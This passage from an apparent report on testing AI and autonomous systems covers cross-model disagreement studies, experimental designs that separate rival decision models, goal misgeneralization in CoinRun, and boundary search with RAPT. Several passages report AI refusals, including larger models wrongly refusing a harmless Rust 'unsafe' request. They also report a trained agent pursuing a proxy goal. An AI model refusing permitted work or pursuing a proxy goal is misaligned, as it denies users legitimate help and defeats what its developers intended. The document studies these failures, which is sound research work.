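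The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write a request for each pair that made it hard to satisfy both, plus two versions from users who clearly favoured one value or the other. In one example, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The model can either follow the instruction or give sound business advice. After discarding failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests and selected a varied set of about 300,000.

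A Claude model wrote a scale for each request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and placed every answer on it so that the answers could be compared. The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value, across the twelve models' results. The researchers counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If six models score 1 and six score 4, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. If one model scores 0 and eleven score 6, it is 1.66, so a single extreme answer can also reach the threshold.

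At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The researchers then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judged each answer. o3 was also one of the five models under test. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 requests.

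| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

As expected, at least one model fails more often when the answers differ more, because a wider range of answers is more likely to include a bad one. A wider range should also be more likely to include a good one, yet all five models failed together 4.6 times as often. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specification itself is at fault. For example, it tells models both to assume good intentions and to avoid certain risks, and these rules conflict on some requests for information. When the researchers sorted requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the share that all five failed ranged from 0.7% to 9.7%.

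The ratio of 4.6 is imprecise because it compares about 51 requests with 11, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 9. The failure rates also depend heavily on the judges, any two of which agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. If one judge's objection were enough for an answer to fail, the highest rate would be 49.4% instead of 9.7%. In a blog post about the study, Zhang and colleagues say that they relied mainly on Claude models to measure disagreement, and that training data and other influences may also explain why models differ.

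More recent studies compare how models judge ordinary conversations. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three leading models used a detailed set of definitions to label real conversations as harmful or harmless. They disagreed 191 times, and the largest groups of disagreements pointed to unclear rules, such as how to treat role-play about real people. In 93% of the disagreements between a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, and the larger one, the smaller model flagged a conversation that the larger one had passed, typically because it reacted to a harmful keyword and overlooked an exception in the rules.

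*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives two models the same 1,000 real user prompts. In one of the methods it compares, another language model describes how each pair of answers differs and then summarises the recurring patterns. This can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for, but 1,000 ordinary prompts will probably miss rare differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead compares the internal activity of two models, which requires access to the internals of both.

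### Errors that both systems share

Comparing two systems will not reveal a mistake that both make. Suppose two versions each fail at 10 of 10,000 test points, and 8 of those failures are the same. A perfect comparison would find the 4 points where only one version fails but miss the 8 where both fail. Shared errors may be common between two versions of one product because they share much of their design.

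Systems with different designs can share errors too. Engineers designed the decision logic of ACAS X and TCAS in completely different ways, yet Lee and colleagues report that both development teams were working on the problem of conflicting messages among three aircraft. A differential search would have given little reward for finding this problem, because the bonus for one system's failure cancels the penalty for the other's.

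Language models often learn from similar data, so *Beyond Leaderboards* treats their agreement as only weak evidence that an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues report that all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation of the specification, under which models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, but they acknowledge that it also calls for factual accuracy. Either way, a search for disagreement among these models would have missed the request.

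To find errors that two systems share, testers need to compare behaviour with something other than a second system, such as a written requirement. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, for example, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user request that lead a single model to violate its specification.

### Why chosen cases exaggerate the difference

The search found ACAS X failures that TCAS would have avoided in 10 of 2,700 encounters, or 0.37%. That is 21 times the rate of all ACAS X failures in random sampling, including those where TCAS would have failed too. As with the search of ACAS X alone, the success rate does not measure how often the systems would differ in use. The 70,000 requests on which language models diverged do not measure this either, because the researchers designed them to provoke disagreement.

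Selecting only the cases where two versions disagree can make them look different when they aren't. Suppose each of two versions of a language model has a 10% chance of refusing any of 1,000 borderline questions. If testers ask each version every question once, the chance that one refuses a given question and the other answers it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so the versions will differ on about 180 questions. If the testers keep only those, the versions will appear to disagree every time, but when asked the same 180 questions again, they will differ on only about 32.

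The testers could also wrongly conclude that the update had made the new version too cautious, because it refused about 90 questions that the old version answered. If both versions were given those 90 questions again, each would refuse about 9.

Repeating the questions exposes this mistake. Testers making a general claim, such as "the new version refuses more medical questions", should also check it on questions they did not use to form it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) does this by splitting the prompts into two sets. A language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers from one set and proposes a difference between the versions, which the researchers then test statistically on the other set. The researchers would still need prompts that reflect actual use to estimate how often users would encounter the difference.

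### Differences that are not defects

Two systems can differ without either being wrong. *Doc2CI* (2026) had language models write configuration files, which tell a server how to build and test software, and examined 86 cases in which the models' scores differed widely. In 68 of them, the cause was the way the benchmark worked or how complete the files were, while the other 18 involved broken or invalid output. In one case, the instructions asked for a particular version of an operating system, and two models specified it in different but equally correct ways.

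A difference may also reveal a fault in the more advanced system. Zhang and colleagues found that smaller models correctly treated a routine programming request as harmless, while some larger models refused it because it involved a Rust language feature called "unsafe", a mistake that a programmer could see at once.

Other differences are harder to judge. In the braking example, the updated vehicle brakes at 80 m instead of 40 m when travelling at 20 m/s. It stops more gently, but drivers behind it may not expect it to slow down so early. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how those drivers react, and the testers could not learn that by comparing the two versions on an empty road.

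## Choosing tests that separate rival decision models

Testers can look for disagreement between two decision models of one system much as they look for disagreement between two systems. They can calculate what each model predicts, so they only have to run the system itself. The more the rival models' predictions differ on a test, the more that test is worth running.

Statisticians have worked on finding tests that separate rival models since the 1960s, often for chemists with several possible equations for one reaction. Researchers in machine learning and psychology have built tests on the same principle.

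### How strongly a result favours one model

As a formula, the likelihood ratio of model A to model B is

*P*(result | A) / *P*(result | B)

where *P*(result | A) is the probability of the result if model A is true. To update their beliefs, testers multiply the odds they gave A over B before the run by this ratio.

In the braking example, testers can start a simulation with the vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle 30 m ahead, then record whether the software brakes at once. The distance model predicts that it will not, because the obstacle is more than 20 m away. The time and deceleration models predict that it will, because they have braking start at 40 m and 80 m respectively. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of contradicting the true model's prediction, for instance because of sensor noise.

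If the vehicle brakes, the likelihood ratio of the time model to the distance model is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Testers who had thought the distance model twice as probable as the time model would now favour the time model by 19 to 2. The likelihood ratio of the time model to the deceleration model is 1, so the run doesn't help testers choose between those two.

Ratios from independent runs multiply, so two braking results would favour the time model over the distance model by 361 to 1. The ratios can't simply be multiplied if both runs share a cause of error. A misaligned radar that produced a misleading result once would probably produce it again, so the second run would add little evidence. Between repeats, testers should therefore vary anything they suspect of causing errors.

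### How much a run should tell, calculated in advance

Testers can calculate a likelihood ratio only for a particular result. To choose between tests beforehand, they have to average over the results they might get, and for that they need a measure of how unsure they are. The usual one is Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of model *i*. The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one model is certain, 1 bit when two models are equally probable and 1.585 bits when three are. The expected information gain of a test is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the test, with each possible result weighted by its probability. *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) describes this as the most common Bayesian criterion for telling models apart.

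If the three braking models are equally probable, the run at 20 m/s and 30 m can end in two ways.

| Result | Probability | Distance model | Time model | Deceleration model | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 65% | 2.6% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 1.146 bits |
| Does not brake | 35% | 90.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.549 bits |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.937 bits, so the expected gain is 1.585 − 0.937, or about 0.65 bits. A run at 20 m/s and 60 m has the same expected gain. Only the deceleration model predicts braking in that run, so the run separates that model from the other two.

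The three models always agree at 10 m/s, so every run at that speed provides 0 bits of information about which model is correct. Even a result that none of them predicted would leave each model's probability at one third.

Noise reduces how much information a good test point can give. If runs never departed from the true model's prediction, the run at 30 m would give 0.92 bits on average. If they departed 20% of the time, it would give only 0.25 bits, so it may be better to fix a noisy sensor before making more runs.

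A more detailed measurement also gives more information. Suppose the vehicle instead approaches the obstacle from far away at 20 m/s and testers record where it starts to brake. If the result has a 95% chance of matching the true model's prediction and a 2.5% chance of matching each of the other two, the run yields about 1.25 bits. Yes-or-no runs are still useful when they are quick and easy to repeat, as in a simulator, or when the system is choosing between two actions.

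### Why the second test should wait for the first

The best second run depends on the result of the first. The table gives the expected gain, in bits, from each of two possible second runs at 20 m/s.

| Second run | If the vehicle braked at 30 m | If it did not brake at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m again | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 60 m | 0.71 | 0.16 |

If the vehicle brakes at 30 m, that is evidence against the distance model, and the testers need a second run that separates the other two. If it does not brake, the distance model is the best supported, and it is better to repeat the run to check that the result was not a fluke. Testers who fix both runs in advance cannot use the first result to choose the second run.

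Suppose the vehicle brakes at 30 m, so the testers try 60 m, and it does not brake. The probability of both results is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 under the time model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 under each of the others. Dividing each by their total across the three models gives 90.5% for the time model and 4.8% each for the distance and deceleration models. The distance model's probability rose from 2.6% after the first test because it correctly predicted the second result. Testers who had started with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for the distance, time and deceleration models would now give the time model 89%, so the different starting point now makes little difference.

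Porter and colleagues want tools for planning test points as results come in, because defence programmes often design large test events years ahead. Industry has used such sequential designs for decades, but Porter and colleagues see unsolved problems in applying them to autonomous systems, such as how to screen out unimportant factors that are categorical rather than numerical.

### Testing where predictions are furthest apart

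Hunter and Reiner published a simple rule for choosing the next test in 1965. As *Robust Discrimination Designs* explains it, testers fit two models to the results so far and choose the conditions *x* that maximise

[*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)]²

where *f*₁(*x*) and *f*₂(*x*) are the two fitted models' predictions. They run the test, refit both models and repeat. *GPdoemd* (2018), which describes a software package for designing such experiments, calls this the fundamental principle of the field.

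The rule suits two models that predict a measured quantity, such as a braking distance. It also assumes that measurement errors have the same variance throughout, as *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) points out. Box and Hill proposed a criterion in 1967 that avoids this assumption and can compare more than two models. For normally distributed errors, it is

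*D*(*x*) = ½ Σ *pᵢpⱼ* { (*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)²/(*sᵢsⱼ*) + [*fᵢ*(*x*) − *fⱼ*(*x*)]² (1/*sᵢ* + 1/*sⱼ*) }

where the sum covers every pair of models, *pᵢ* is the current probability of model *i*, and *sᵢ* is the variance of the result that model *i* predicts. That variance combines measurement error with uncertainty about the model's own settings. A gap between two predictions therefore counts for more when both are precise and both models are still plausible.

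The two rules can rate the same tests very differently. Suppose only the time and deceleration models remain and are equally probable. Testers measure braking distance with a standard deviation of 1 m, and each model's prediction has a further standard deviation of 10% because its threshold is uncertain.

| Speed | Time model | Deceleration model | Hunter and Reiner's score | Box and Hill's score |
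|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 ± 1 m | 5 ± 0.5 m | 25 | 4.1 |
| 10 m/s | 20 ± 2 m | 20 ± 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m/s | 30 ± 3 m | 45 ± 4.5 m | 225 | 4.2 |
| 20 m/s | 40 ± 4 m | 80 ± 8 m | 1,600 | 15.1 |

The 20 m/s test scores highest under both rules. If it is too dangerous to run live, the testers could consider 15 m/s or 5 m/s. Under Hunter and Reiner's rule, the 15 m/s test scores nine times as high as the 5 m/s test. Under Box and Hill's, the two score almost equally, because the models' predictions differ less at 5 m/s but are more precise. By that second rule, the testers could run the safer 5 m/s test and lose very little.

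Box and Hill's score is an upper limit on the expected information gain. It is easier to calculate than the gain itself, but it can be much larger. A test can yield at most 1 bit about which of two models is right, or 0.69 in the score's natural-logarithm units, so a score of 15.1 is useful only for ranking tests.

The available tests may eventually fail to separate the remaining models. *GPdoemd* describes a stopping rule that Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed in 1983, which scores each test by comparing the difference between two models' predictions with the uncertainty. Testers should stop if even the best test does not score sufficiently above 1. They could then buy a more accurate instrument, test over a wider range, or settle for separating groups of models. Knowing that the vehicle uses some rule based on speed, for example, may be enough.

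### When a rival model has adjustable settings

The calculations so far assume that the deceleration model's threshold is at least roughly known. If nobody knows it, testers can choose it after the run to fit the result. Braking at 40 m when travelling at 20 m/s fits the time model, but it also fits a deceleration model with a threshold of 5 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s². The two results that gave the time model a probability of 90.5% also fit this version of the deceleration model. That probability is relative only to the versions of the rival models that the testers wrote down.

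Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion of 1975, called T-optimality, deals with adjustable settings. Testers take one model as true and assume values for its settings. For any proposed set of tests, they find the settings that bring the rival's predictions closest to the true model's. They then choose the set for which even this best version of the rival does worst. Atkinson and Bogacka (2011), in *Optimum Designs for the Equality of Parameters in Enzyme Inhibition Kinetic Models*, give the quantity to maximise, which in simpler notation is

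Δ = Σ *wᵢ* [*f*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*xᵢ*) − *f*ᵣᵢᵥₐₗ(*xᵢ*)]²

where *wᵢ* is the share of runs at conditions *xᵢ* and *f*ᵣᵢᵥₐₗ uses the closest-fitting settings.

Suppose the time model is true, the deceleration threshold is unknown and testers can use any speed up to 20 m/s. Runs at a single speed give Δ = 0, because some deceleration threshold always fits them. The T-optimal design puts about 85% of the runs at 8.3 m/s and 15% at 20 m/s. The closest deceleration model then has a threshold of about 4.1 m/s². It is wrong by 8.3 m at both speeds, predicting braking at 8.3 m instead of 16.6 m at the lower speed and at 48.3 m instead of 40 m at the higher speed.

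When the thresholds were fixed, speeds near 10 m/s were a poor choice because the models' predictions almost coincided. If the threshold can be adjusted, a run at 8.3 m/s is valuable when combined with one at 20 m/s. A selection rule that evaluates only the next run could miss this pair, because neither speed separates the models by itself.

T-optimality suits testers who must plan a batch of tests together, for example because they have booked a track for one week. The standard theory assumes independent errors of constant variance. The design also depends on which model testers take as true and the settings they assume for it, so a wrong guess about either can produce a poor design. One precaution is to average the criterion over several plausible settings.

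Atkinson and Bogacka show how inefficient an even spread of tests can be. They compare two equations for the speed of an enzyme reaction slowed by an inhibitor. A typical experiment in that field uses a grid of 121 combinations, with 11 concentrations of each of two substances from 0 to 100. The grid was only 1.1% to 3.4% as efficient as the T-optimal design at telling the equations apart, so it would need roughly 30 to 90 times as many measurements.

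The T-optimal designs used only four combinations, all with an inhibitor concentration below 4. On the grid, 110 of the 121 combinations had a concentration of at least 10, which slows the reaction to about a tenth of its normal speed or less and leaves little difference between the models to measure. The size of the loss is specific to these equations, but testers who space speeds and distances evenly across a test space also risk running most of their tests where the rival models barely differ.

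### Calculating the information directly

Hunter and Reiner's rule and T-optimality compare predicted quantities, so they do not directly suit a choice between actions. Entropy-based designs work with any result to which the models assign a probability, including "brakes" or "does not brake". *Entropy-Based Experimental Design for Optimal Model Discrimination in the Geosciences* (Nowak and Guthke, 2016) develops a method that maximises the information an experiment provides about which model to choose. In its case study, the rival models describe how an industrial solvent binds to clay, and many of their settings are uncertain.

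The principle is the same as for the figure of 0.65 bits, but the calculation is much larger. For each candidate test, testers have to work out which results each model could produce, across all its plausible settings, and how each result would change the models' probabilities. This is easy for three braking rules but slow when the models are large simulations. The Department of Defense already uses designs that aim to reduce statistical error and detect effects, and Porter and colleagues point to entropy-based designs as one alternative.

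### Moving the coin in a video game

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated two decision models by moving one object. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

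Two decision models fitted this behaviour, one in which the program seeks the coin and one in which it goes right. The game automatically generated levels with different layouts, but no number of them could separate the two models while the coin stayed at the end of every level.

Langosco and colleagues tested the program by putting the coin in random places that the player could reach. The program generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles competently. The model "seeks the coin" had predicted that the program would go to the coin wherever it was.

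These results also fitted a third model, in which the program heads for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. Under this model, the program should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The permeable wall also showed that a decision model taken from only one part of a system can be wrong. The program had one component that chose its moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest when the player was just to the left of the wall, so a tester who looked only at the estimate would have wrongly concluded that the program headed for the wall.

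The choice of what to record also matters, because a program can collect the coin without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with a program trained on 100,000 levels, which then collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple baseline that always moved right, with or without a jump or a downward move, collected the coin in 55.50% of levels because it often ran into it by accident, so the program's rate is only weak support for the coin-seeking model.

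Suppose a program that sought the coin would collect it in 95% of levels, and one that only went right would collect it in 55.5%. Each collected coin would favour the coin-seeking model by only 1.7 to 1, while each missed coin would favour the other model by 0.445/0.05, or 8.9 to 1. The program missed about 41% of the coins, so the evidence is overwhelmingly against coin-seeking, even though the program collected most of the coins. Placing every coin well off the shortest route to the right would have made each run more informative.

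In one test of conflicting cues, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It should choose the gem if it recognised its target by colour, and the line if it recognised its target by shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

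In another maze, the program had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The researchers separated the rival models by changing the ratio of keys to chests, without having to remove or move a cue.

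A few training examples in which the cues conflict can change what a system learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the program became much better at pursuing it elsewhere. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the test levels. It therefore helps to ask a developer whether two cues ever conflicted in the training data, even rarely. A decision model that fitted the system before developers added such examples may be wrong afterwards.

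### Images that rival models classify differently

When rival models are too complex for anyone to see where they disagree, a computer can search for test cases that make their predictions differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this with neural networks that model how people recognise images. The system under test was the human observer, and each network was a rival decision model.

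Networks that classify ordinary images accurately mostly agree with one another about them, so such images do little to separate the best candidates. Golan and colleagues instead generated images that one network classified as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. For networks A and B, they scored an image by the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
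- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, and B gives 0.2 for a 7 and 0.85 for a 3, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9 (1 − 0.1), 0.85 and 0.8 (1 − 0.2), so the score is the smallest, 0.8. If B gave 0.7 for a 7 instead, the last number and the score would fall to 0.3. The computer started with random noise and adjusted the image step by step to raise the score. An image counted as sufficiently controversial if it scored 0.75 or more.

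If two networks each confidently detect a different digit in the same image, people's answers cannot agree with both, so they must count against at least one network and can count against both. Many of these images looked like meaningless noise to people.

The first experiment compared nine networks on handwritten digits, and the second compared seven on small photographs of animals and vehicles.

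| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 7 |
| Pairs of networks | 36 | 21 |
| Controversial images shown to each person | 720 | 420 |
| Ordinary images shown to each person | 100 | 60 |
| People | 30 | 60 |

Participants rated how likely each image was to contain each digit or type of object. The researchers then measured how closely each network's probabilities correlated with people's ratings. The best networks in both experiments had learned what images of each class look like, in addition to how to tell the classes apart. In the digit experiment, the best network had done worse than several others at predicting people's responses to the ordinary images, so a comparison on those images alone would have chosen a different model.

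Golan and colleagues also estimated how well a correct model could do, given that people disagree with one another, by predicting each person's ratings from the average response of the other participants. Every network did significantly worse than this average, so none fully explained how people recognised the images.

The researchers say they would ideally have chosen images by expected reduction in entropy, but found this too difficult for such complex networks without strong assumptions. Their score compares only one pair of networks at a time, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Nine networks form 36 pairs, and with 90 ways to assign two different digits to a pair, the computer had to attempt 3,240 images. They also used only one trained copy of each type of network, and its quirks may not be typical of that type.

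Vehicle testers could use the same kind of search in a simulator to find scenes where one decision model predicts braking and its rival does not. They would need to limit the search to scenes they could build, since a noise pattern that separates two models on a screen may have no equivalent on a road. In a more recent example of designed conflict, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that set two values against each other, although they compared different language models rather than rival decision models of one system.

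### Choosing the best of a bad set

A method that ranks the models on a list will produce a winner even if all of them are wrong. The probabilities in the braking example add up to 100% only because the testers assumed that one of the three models was true.

As a safeguard, testers can add a catch-all model to represent any unlisted explanation. It predicts braking half the time at every test point. At 20 m/s and 30 m, one braking result favours the time model over the distance model by 19 to 1, but over the catch-all by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1. If the four models start out equally probable, the results at 30 m and 60 m give the time model a probability of 72%, compared with 90.5% without the catch-all. The catch-all has 20%, and the other two models have about 4% each.

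The difference is much larger when the leading model is poor. Suppose testers make ten runs at points where the time and distance models predict opposite results, and the time model is right seven times. It beats the distance model by 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1, but the catch-all beats the time model by 11 to 1, because a model that is supposed to be right 95% of the time would rarely miss three runs out of ten. On average, the catch-all gains on the time model whenever the time model is right in fewer than about 78% of runs.

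Including the catch-all also changes which tests are worth running. With only the original three models, a run at 10 m/s and 15 m was expected to yield no information because all three predicted braking. With the catch-all as a fourth, equally probable model, that run is expected to yield about 0.18 bits, compared with 0.50 for the run at 20 m/s and 30 m. Some of the budget should therefore still go to tests on which all the listed models agree, because an unexpected result would count against all of them at once.

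The figure of one half is arbitrary. A model can beat a catch-all more easily if its predictions are precise. If testers measure braking distance and the catch-all spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 100 m, any 6 m range has a probability of 6% under the catch-all. A result within 3 m of the time model's prediction then favours the time model by about 16 to 1.

Testers can also check a model without comparing it with its rivals. *GPdoemd* describes one such check, used by Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti. If a model is correct, its prediction errors should scatter around zero with the variance expected from the measurements. Suppose the expected standard deviation is 1.5 m and the vehicle brakes 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3 m earlier than the model predicts in five runs. Squaring each error, dividing by 1.5² and adding the results gives about 26. A correct model would produce a total that high in fewer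 than one in 1,000 sets of five runs, so the result is strong evidence against the model even if every rival fits worse.

This check needs a good estimate of the noise, but testers may not know how much of a system's variation any model could explain. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes the same problem in psychology, where researchers build models by hand and cannot tell whether the remaining errors reflect natural variability or a missing idea. It suggests also fitting a neural network to the behaviour, because a network can pick up patterns that no researcher thought to include. If the time model predicts 80% of a vehicle's choices in new runs and a network predicts 95%, the time model has missed something predictable. If both predict 80%, the remaining errors may be noise or depend on a condition that nobody recorded.

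*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) compared a general model called Centaur with numerous established models of human thinking, in the equivalent of 16 contests of ten experiments each. Centaur predicted people's choices better in every contest, which suggests that hand-built models often leave something out. The experiments were not designed to make the models disagree, and predicting a choice better does not by itself explain it. A tester could use a model like Centaur to learn that every candidate rule is incomplete, but would still have to find out what was missing before writing a better one.

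## Locating discontinuities in behaviour

Testers can find what a decision model leaves out by looking for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the system's behaviour. An abrupt change suggests which condition the system was responding to, and at what value. Testers can search for these discontinuities without a rival model, which a discriminating test requires.

### Three things that can jump

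A small change in conditions can abruptly alter what the system does, how well it performs, or whether the testers' prediction is right. In the braking example, these changes occur at different distances.

Suppose testers start a simulation at 20 m/s with the obstacle at a chosen distance and record whether the software brakes at once. They believe the time model, which predicts that the software will brake at once if the obstacle is within 40 m, but the software does so if the obstacle is within 55 m. The vehicle slows by 7 m/s every second, so it needs 28.6 m to stop.

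| Starting distance | Brakes at once? | Time model's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Yes | Right | Hits the obstacle |
| 35 m | Yes | Right | Stops 6 m short |
| 50 m | Yes | Wrong | Stops 21 m short |
| 58 m | No | Right | Stops 26 m short |

The vehicle's behaviour changes at 55 m, though it stops safely on both sides. Its performance changes at 28.6 m, from a collision to a safe stop, though it brakes immediately on both sides. Engineers call this kind of jump a performance boundary. The time model's predictions are wrong between 40 and 55 m because they change at 40 m, where the vehicle's behaviour does not.

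### Bad performance or bad predictions

Testers disagree about which kind of discontinuity to look for. Porter and colleagues report that people in US defence testing usually take the search for discontinuities to mean finding where performance turns from good to bad. This is an impression based on workshops and conversations rather than a survey.

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, argues that testers learn little in regions where the system is almost sure to succeed or almost sure to fail. Near a performance boundary, the software has to make a decision that matters. Scenarios there are also the most sensitive to changes in the software, which makes them useful for comparing versions. Searching for boundaries requires only a record of outcomes, so testers can begin before they have a decision model.

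Porter and colleagues prefer to look for places where predictions turn from accurate to inaccurate. In software made of hand-written rules, performance can change abruptly because one rule stops applying and another takes over. They think such a switch is less likely in a neural network, which computes one mathematical function over all its inputs. If a neural network suddenly does badly, it has probably processed the new situation just as it processed the old ones, and the testers were wrong about what it was doing. The testers may have left out a condition that matters, or assumed the wrong relationship between the right conditions.

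Even if a neural network's scores for "brake" and "drive on" vary smoothly with its input, the vehicle can change its behaviour abruptly, because it takes whichever action scores higher. If the two scores sum to 1, a drop in the braking score from 0.501 to 0.499 is enough to make the vehicle stop braking.

The approach Porter and colleagues prefer also requires a model that makes predictions, so it cannot guide the first runs on an unfamiliar system. Testers can combine the two approaches by using abrupt changes in outcome to build a first model, then looking for places where that model fails. Porter and colleagues do recommend the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which searches for performance boundaries, for early checks of rule-based systems, but they caution that it may not suit systems that learn from data.

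### Bisecting one factor

When only one factor varies, testers can find a jump by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint between two conditions that gave different results. At 20 m/s, the vehicle brakes when the obstacle is 30 m away and does not brake when it is 60 m away, so its behaviour changes between those distances.

| Run | Starting distance | Result | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
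| 1 | 45 m | Brakes | 45 and 60 m |
| 2 | 52.5 m | Brakes | 52.5 and 60 m |
| 3 | 56.3 m | Does not brake | 52.5 and 56.3 m |
| 4 | 54.4 m | Brakes | 54.4 and 56.3 m |
| 5 | 55.3 m | Does not brake | 54.4 and 55.3 m |

Bisection locates the change near 55 m, to within a metre, in five runs, while testing every metre from 31 to 59 m would take 29. In general, narrowing a range of width *L* to width *w* takes about log₂(*L*/*w*) bisections, rounded up. Locating the change to within 10 cm would therefore take nine runs, compared with 299 if testers tried every 10 cm.

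The time model predicted that the vehicle would not brake beyond 40 m. Even with a tolerance of 3 m, three of the five runs contradict it. If each run had a 5% chance of contradicting a correct model, all three would do so only once in 8,000 times, so the time model is refuted. Many rules could give a threshold of 55 m at one speed, so the result does not show which model should replace it.

Bisection is vulnerable to noise. If each of the five runs has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. An error in the first run can distort the estimate most. If the vehicle failed to brake at 45 m because of a sensor fault, the testers would search between 30 and 45 m, see braking every time, and conclude that the change was just below 45 m. An estimate very close to the end of an earlier interval is therefore a reason to repeat the run at that end. Testers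 could also make three runs at each distance and use the majority result. That takes 15 runs and raises the chance of five correct results to 96%, provided the errors are independent.

The method also assumes that the behaviour changes only once. If the vehicle ignored obstacles between 34 and 36 m, these five runs would not reveal it.

### Searching several factors at once

If testers vary speed as well as distance, the threshold becomes a curve, with a different braking distance at each speed. With three factors, it becomes a surface. Testers could bisect along one line after another, but they would first need to know which lines to search.

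The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, or RAPT, automates this search. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built it to help test ranges choose a few live trials from a very large number of simulated ones. As Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, and Mullins's dissertation describe it, the process works as follows:

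1. Testers list the factors to vary, the range of each, and the scores that describe a run, such as whether the vehicle reached its goal.
2. The program simulates a first batch of randomly chosen test points.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical surface that gives a predicted score at every point, together with an uncertainty that grows with distance from earlier runs.
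4. It proposes many new points at random, rates each one, and simulates those with the highest ratings.
5. It refits the surface and repeats the last step until the budget runs out.
6. It groups the results by type of outcome and picks out pairs of neighbouring points from different groups.

The dissertation gives the rating in step 4 as

*M*(*x*) = |∇*μ*(*x*)|^*g* · *σ*(*x*)^*v*

where *μ*(*x*) is the predicted score at point *x*, |∇*μ*(*x*)| is the steepness of the surface there, and *σ*(*x*) is the uncertainty. Testers set *g* and *v* to choose between refining the boundaries they have found and exploring elsewhere.

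Here are three invented points.

| Point | Steepness | Uncertainty | Rating with *g* = 1, *v* = 1 | Rating with *g* = 2, *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a known cliff | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.064 |
| On a possible slope | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| On an untested plain | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the program next tests the possible slope. With more weight on steepness, it tests the known cliff again. In both cases it does not test the plain, however uncertain the surface is there, because multiplying by a slope of zero gives zero.

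Fitting a Gaussian process also becomes slow, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. Ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long. Mullins therefore developed a second rating that needs no fitted surface. It multiplies the variation in results among the nearest earlier runs by the average distance to those runs. If the results are categories rather than numbers, the variation is the share of pairs that differ. For example, five neighbours with three successes and two failures form ten pairs, of which six differ, so the variation is 0.6.

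### How well the search finds known boundaries

To measure how well the search found boundaries, the engineers needed to know where the boundaries were, so they invented three mathematical functions. Custom2d has two inputs and contains peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. Plates2d also has two inputs and consists of flat plates at different heights with sharp edges between them. Plates3d is the same as Plates2d but has three inputs.

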